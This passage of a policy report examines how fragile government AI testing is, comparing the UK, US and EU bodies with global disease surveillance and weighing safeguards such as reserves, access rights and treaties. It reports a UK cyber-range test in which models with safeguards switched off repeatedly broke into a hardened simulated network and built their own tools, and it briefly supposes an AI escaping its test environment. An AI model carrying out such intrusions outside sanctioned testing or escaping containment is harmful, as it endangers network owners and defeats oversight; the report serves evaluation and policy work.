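The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger formal powers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe and can evaluate the models itself. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines. A company can still avoid the rules by not offering a model in Europe.

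Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to Britain's, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). An international network brings national institutes together to compare methods, and it has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI. Members can learn how to run tests through the network, but it can't get them models to test.

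| | Budget | Legal basis | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | about $80 million a year, with £120 million more promised | government body without statutory powers | companies volunteer it |
| US centre | $10 million a year | unit of the Commerce Department | voluntary agreements with five developers |
| EU AI Office | part of the Commission's budget | AI Act of 2024 | can demand it for models offered in the EU |
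| International network | members fund their own institutes | agreement among governments | none of its own |

Developers are often the first to use the findings, because they can fix the problems that testers identify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Its findings also reach the top of the British government. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026. According to NIST, the US centre has an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy.

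### What other governments got from the British test of GPT-6

The UK AI Security Institute's latest results, published on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), show what a country without its own testers can get for free. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers use for practice attacks. In April, an AI model became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

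GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

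The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The range also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, a government with no testers of its own now has good reason to think that an AI model could compromise a fairly well-protected network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the range's design, told organisations to reassess their resilience. A bank regulator in Kenya could reasonably give its banks the same advice after reading the report.

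Other governments got the findings later than Britain. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and published the results about two weeks after OpenAI launched it. OpenAI had itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability at launch. The British report therefore gave other countries independent support for OpenAI's warning, which was useful, but less useful than advance notice would have been.

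### How the American centre's priorities changed

The US centre is AI's nearest parallel to a provider that changes its mind. It began under Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI.

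The new duties of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation included protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it", although he also wanted a place where someone could check whether a model was safe.

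Some observers saw more continuity than change. An early draft of the announcement gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group, welcomed the continuation of the centre's core mission under a new name. The agreements of May 2026 support this reading, because they raised the number of participating developers from two to five. But the centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

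The centre was less stable in 2026. Its director left within days of being hired in April. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre got its current name in the autumn, after an executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

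For other governments, the most important change is in what the centre publishes. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. ABC News's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad, because NIST's news list from early December includes new draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps a user do something harmful, open for comment until February 2027.

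In late November the centre's website still featured an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. In April the centre had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a capable foreign institute could have tested them without American help. That institute could not test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Google. The centre has agreements that let it test such models, but a foreign government learns nothing from the tests if they stay unpublished. The unpublished American HIV data present a similar problem.

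Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings the technology industry dislikes could be altered or buried for political reasons. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The health case gives little support to that view, because the White House's own pandemic preparedness office had lost all its staff by June 2025.

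### Does the argument from health carry over?

The argument that AI oversight is fragile in the same way has four premises:

1. The findings of AI tests are a shared good.
2. Few governments supply them.
3. Those governments' priorities can change quickly.
4. Other countries cannot soon replace what they stop supplying.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that an institute that relies on companies' goodwill can lose its access, and the Commons committee wants a law to prevent that. The comparison with disease surveillance is this report's own inference from the evidence on the two subjects, as are most of the judgements that follow about safeguards.

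The first premise is true of published findings. Any number of governments can use the Zero Energy results, and those that paid nothing benefit as much as Britain. But a testing body can easily keep its findings to itself, and sometimes it should. Publishing the exact method a model used to break into a network could help criminals repeat it. The shared good is therefore only the part of the findings that the testing body publishes, and no one outside can check its decisions about what to withhold.

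The second premise needs more revision. In health, one state supplied the money, the laboratories' equipment and many of the experts. In AI, Britain spends about eight times as much on public testing as the United States, but American companies control many of the models that most need testing. If the United States closed its centre, public testing worldwide would lose $10 million a year, only slightly more than the central work of the measles laboratories used to cost. If the leading American developers stopped cooperating with the UK institute, it would lose much of its usefulness even with its budget intact. The dominant provider in AI is therefore a handful of companies, together with the government that can regulate them, and they supply access to models more than money.

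The history of the US centre supports the third premise. It had three names in about a year and a half, and two directors came and went in 2026 alone. Britain has also changed direction, though less sharply. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Companies can change direction even faster, since they don't need a new law or an election.

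Companies do have a reason to keep cooperating, and by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. A developer that passes an outside test can show the result to customers and regulators, which is the kind of individual reward Olson described. This reward is weakest when a company expects to do badly, which is when the public most needs the test.

The fourth premise is partly false, because some parts of AI testing are easier to replace than others. Software is easy to copy, and non-profit organisations around the world have adopted the UK institute's testing tools. Running a test is also cheap, since twelve attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range come to about $2,000 at the median cost. The range was harder to create. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm, SpecterOps. A new institute would need people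 who can do this work, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the UK institute has had to recruit them on lower salaries than private companies pay.

Early access is the hardest part to replace. Anyone can pay to use a released model with its safeguards on, but only the developer can provide it before release or with the safeguards off. Suppose two companies that make six of the ten most capable models each year stop giving the UK institute early access without notice, and Parliament needs a year to pass and enforce a law requiring it. By the rough formula for fragility, the institute would lose 60 percent of that year's early tests, and more money would not restore them.

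### Where the two cases differ

The United States could stop paying for disease surveillance in the DRC, but it couldn't stop Congolese doctors from testing their own patients. It has more control over AI, because many leading developers are within its jurisdiction. The Commons committee notes that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. A government that wanted to keep foreign testers out could pressure those companies, as the first Trump administration pressured countries that kept working with the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence that this had not happened to Britain, since OpenAI let the institute test the model before release and without its cyber safeguards.

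Open-weight models are an exception. Once a Chinese company has released one, it can't refuse access to anybody, and every institute in the network can examine the same model. But by then anyone who might misuse the model can get it too, and nobody can recall it, so there is less chance of acting on what testers find.

Another difference is that one good AI test can inform every country, which makes testing less fragile than surveillance. Someone has to be in Ituri to detect an outbreak there, but a model sold in a hundred countries is much the same in all of them. Hirshleifer called this kind of good a best-shot good, meaning that its level depends on the best performer instead of the poorest. Replacing lost testing capacity is much cheaper because the world does not need an AI institute in every country, but for the same reason each government is tempted to leave the testing to Britain.

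AI containment is closer to a weakest-link good, because the least careful developer can cause an incident that affects everyone. Public testers would need to reach that developer as well as the cooperative ones, and a voluntary system is likely to miss it.

Countries also have no equivalent of the 24-hour rule in the International Health Regulations that would require them all to report when an AI system escapes its test environment or turns out to be much more dangerous than expected. The closest equivalent is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to tell the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes the threshold for "systemic risk", and to report serious incidents. These duties fall on companies that do business in Europe, and the Commission has no general duty to share the information with the rest of the world.

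AI companies in the United States have largely policed themselves. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading ones for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply. Because developers test their own models, a lot of testing would continue even if every public institute closed. In eastern DRC nobody had a comparable commercial reason to keep watching for Ebola. But a company that tests itself can choose what to measure and disclose, so its work is only a partial substitute for public testing.

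Finally, AI changes much faster than viruses usually do. The UK institute first saw a model succeed on a weak network in April, and in November it saw repeated successes on its hardest one. A cyber test from April could no longer distinguish the best models from one another, whereas an Ebola test from 2024 still detects the same virus. An AI institute that reopened after four years would have to start almost from the beginning. Even a gap of a few months would matter, though a team that had stayed together could resume testing within days, without waiting for chemicals or flights.

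### Which safeguards would help

The retreat from health surveillance was an unplanned test of several arrangements that might protect AI oversight. Some worked poorly for health and would need changes before being used for AI.

The WHO charges its members fees set by a formula, and the other members agreed to raise those fees after the United States left. A joint AI testing body could charge its members in the same way, but the formula could recreate the dependence on one funder that it was meant to prevent. The Pan American Health Organization had to shrink when the United States, which is charged half of all member fees, fell behind on its payments. A formula based on the size of each country's AI industry would probably make the United States the largest payer again. It would be safer to base fees on national income and cap each country's share well below the WHO's old 22 percent.

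A notice period protects a testing body only if the body keeps receiving what it depends on until the period ends. American payments to the WHO stopped before then. For AI testing, access to models matters more than the date on which a government formally leaves an agreement. An agreement could require a company that wants to withdraw to keep submitting its new models for another six months. At the pace of releases in 2026, that might cover the next important model and give Parliament time to respond. A British court could probably enforce such a contract against a company more easily than anyone could enforce the American promise to pay the WHO before leaving, especially if the company has offices and customers in Britain. However, companies that now cooperate voluntarily might refuse to sign.

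Limiting one funder's share does not create other funders, though it may be the most obvious protection. The WHO, with its moderate American share, did come through better than the measles network, which had relied on the CDC for nearly all of its central costs. But if the measles network had refused to take more than 40 percent of its income from any one donor, the $2 million that others gave in 2025 would have allowed it to accept only about $1.3 million from the CDC. It would then have had $3.3 million for work that cost $8 million.

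A limit on money would also miss access to models, the kind of support that matters most in AI. Britain is setting up a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funds and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the total at face value, but the credits would be worthless if they withdrew their models. This arrangement may be acceptable for a laboratory that uses AI to study diseases, but it would be a poor way to support an institute that has to judge those companies.

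Second laboratories helped keep the influenza network running while the CDC was silent. In AI, a second tester is useful only if it gets access to models by a different route from the first. If Britain, France and Japan all depend on the same company's goodwill, they can all lose access on the same day. The EU's legal powers are valuable for this reason, even to countries outside Europe, if the AI Office uses them and publishes what it learns. A second tester should also design its own tests, or it may share the first one's blind spots, as laboratories that relied on the same Ebola cartridge did in 2026.

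Publishing methods makes it easier for another country to take over. The household surveys survived partly because their standards and past data still existed when a new donor arrived. Publishing AI tests creates an extra problem, because companies can train models on them, and the tests then measure memory more than ability. This problem applies to the US centre's first benchmark with a private company, Scale AI. The benchmark has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale has used it to evaluate about 30 models. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's Max Fenkell says the test data have to stay hidden for the results to be trustworthy.

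Testers could publish a test's design and results while giving a sealed copy of the questions to a second institute. That would protect the test if one institute suddenly closed, much as the backup copies ICF is arranging would protect the survey archive. But the copy would not stay useful for long unless people kept writing new questions. One cyber range took five months to build, and the new models beat it the first time the institute tested them on it.

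Reserve funds are the simplest safeguard. ICF's own money kept the survey archive online until the Gates grant arrived. Half a year's budget would be about $5 million for the US centre and $40 million for the UK institute. The reserve would mainly serve to keep the staff. USAID's outbreak team collapsed within weeks, and AI testers can find better-paid work even faster than epidemiologists can. A reserve must belong to the testing body or to an independent trustee, because a government that has lost interest could otherwise take it back. A reserve would not give testers access if companies refused it.

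Two published proposals go beyond this list. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. That overlooks the UK institute, which designs its own tests, though it still depends on companies to grant it access. An independent fund would reduce the influence of any one government or company over the testers, but it would still need a steady source of income, which the WHO's flexible accounts lacked.

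The other proposal is a legal right of access, and the Commons committee lists the lack of one among ten gaps in Britain's rules. In June a US House committee took a more modest step, approving a bill to put the US centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it couldn't make an unwilling administration staff the centre or publish its work. Congress had also created by law the White House pandemic office, which still emptied in 2025.

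In October the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Of all these safeguards, a right of access comes closest to addressing the weakness that the comparison with health reveals. But companies may tell a regulator less than they now tell a research partner, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A company could also decide that Britain is too small a market to justify complying, so the power would be more credible if Britain and the EU used their powers together.

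An international treaty could add the missing duty to report. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The health regulations are a warning to its drafters, because they gave every country duties without settling who would pay for them, and the United States rejected the latest amendments. An AI convention could perhaps start without most governments, but it would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.
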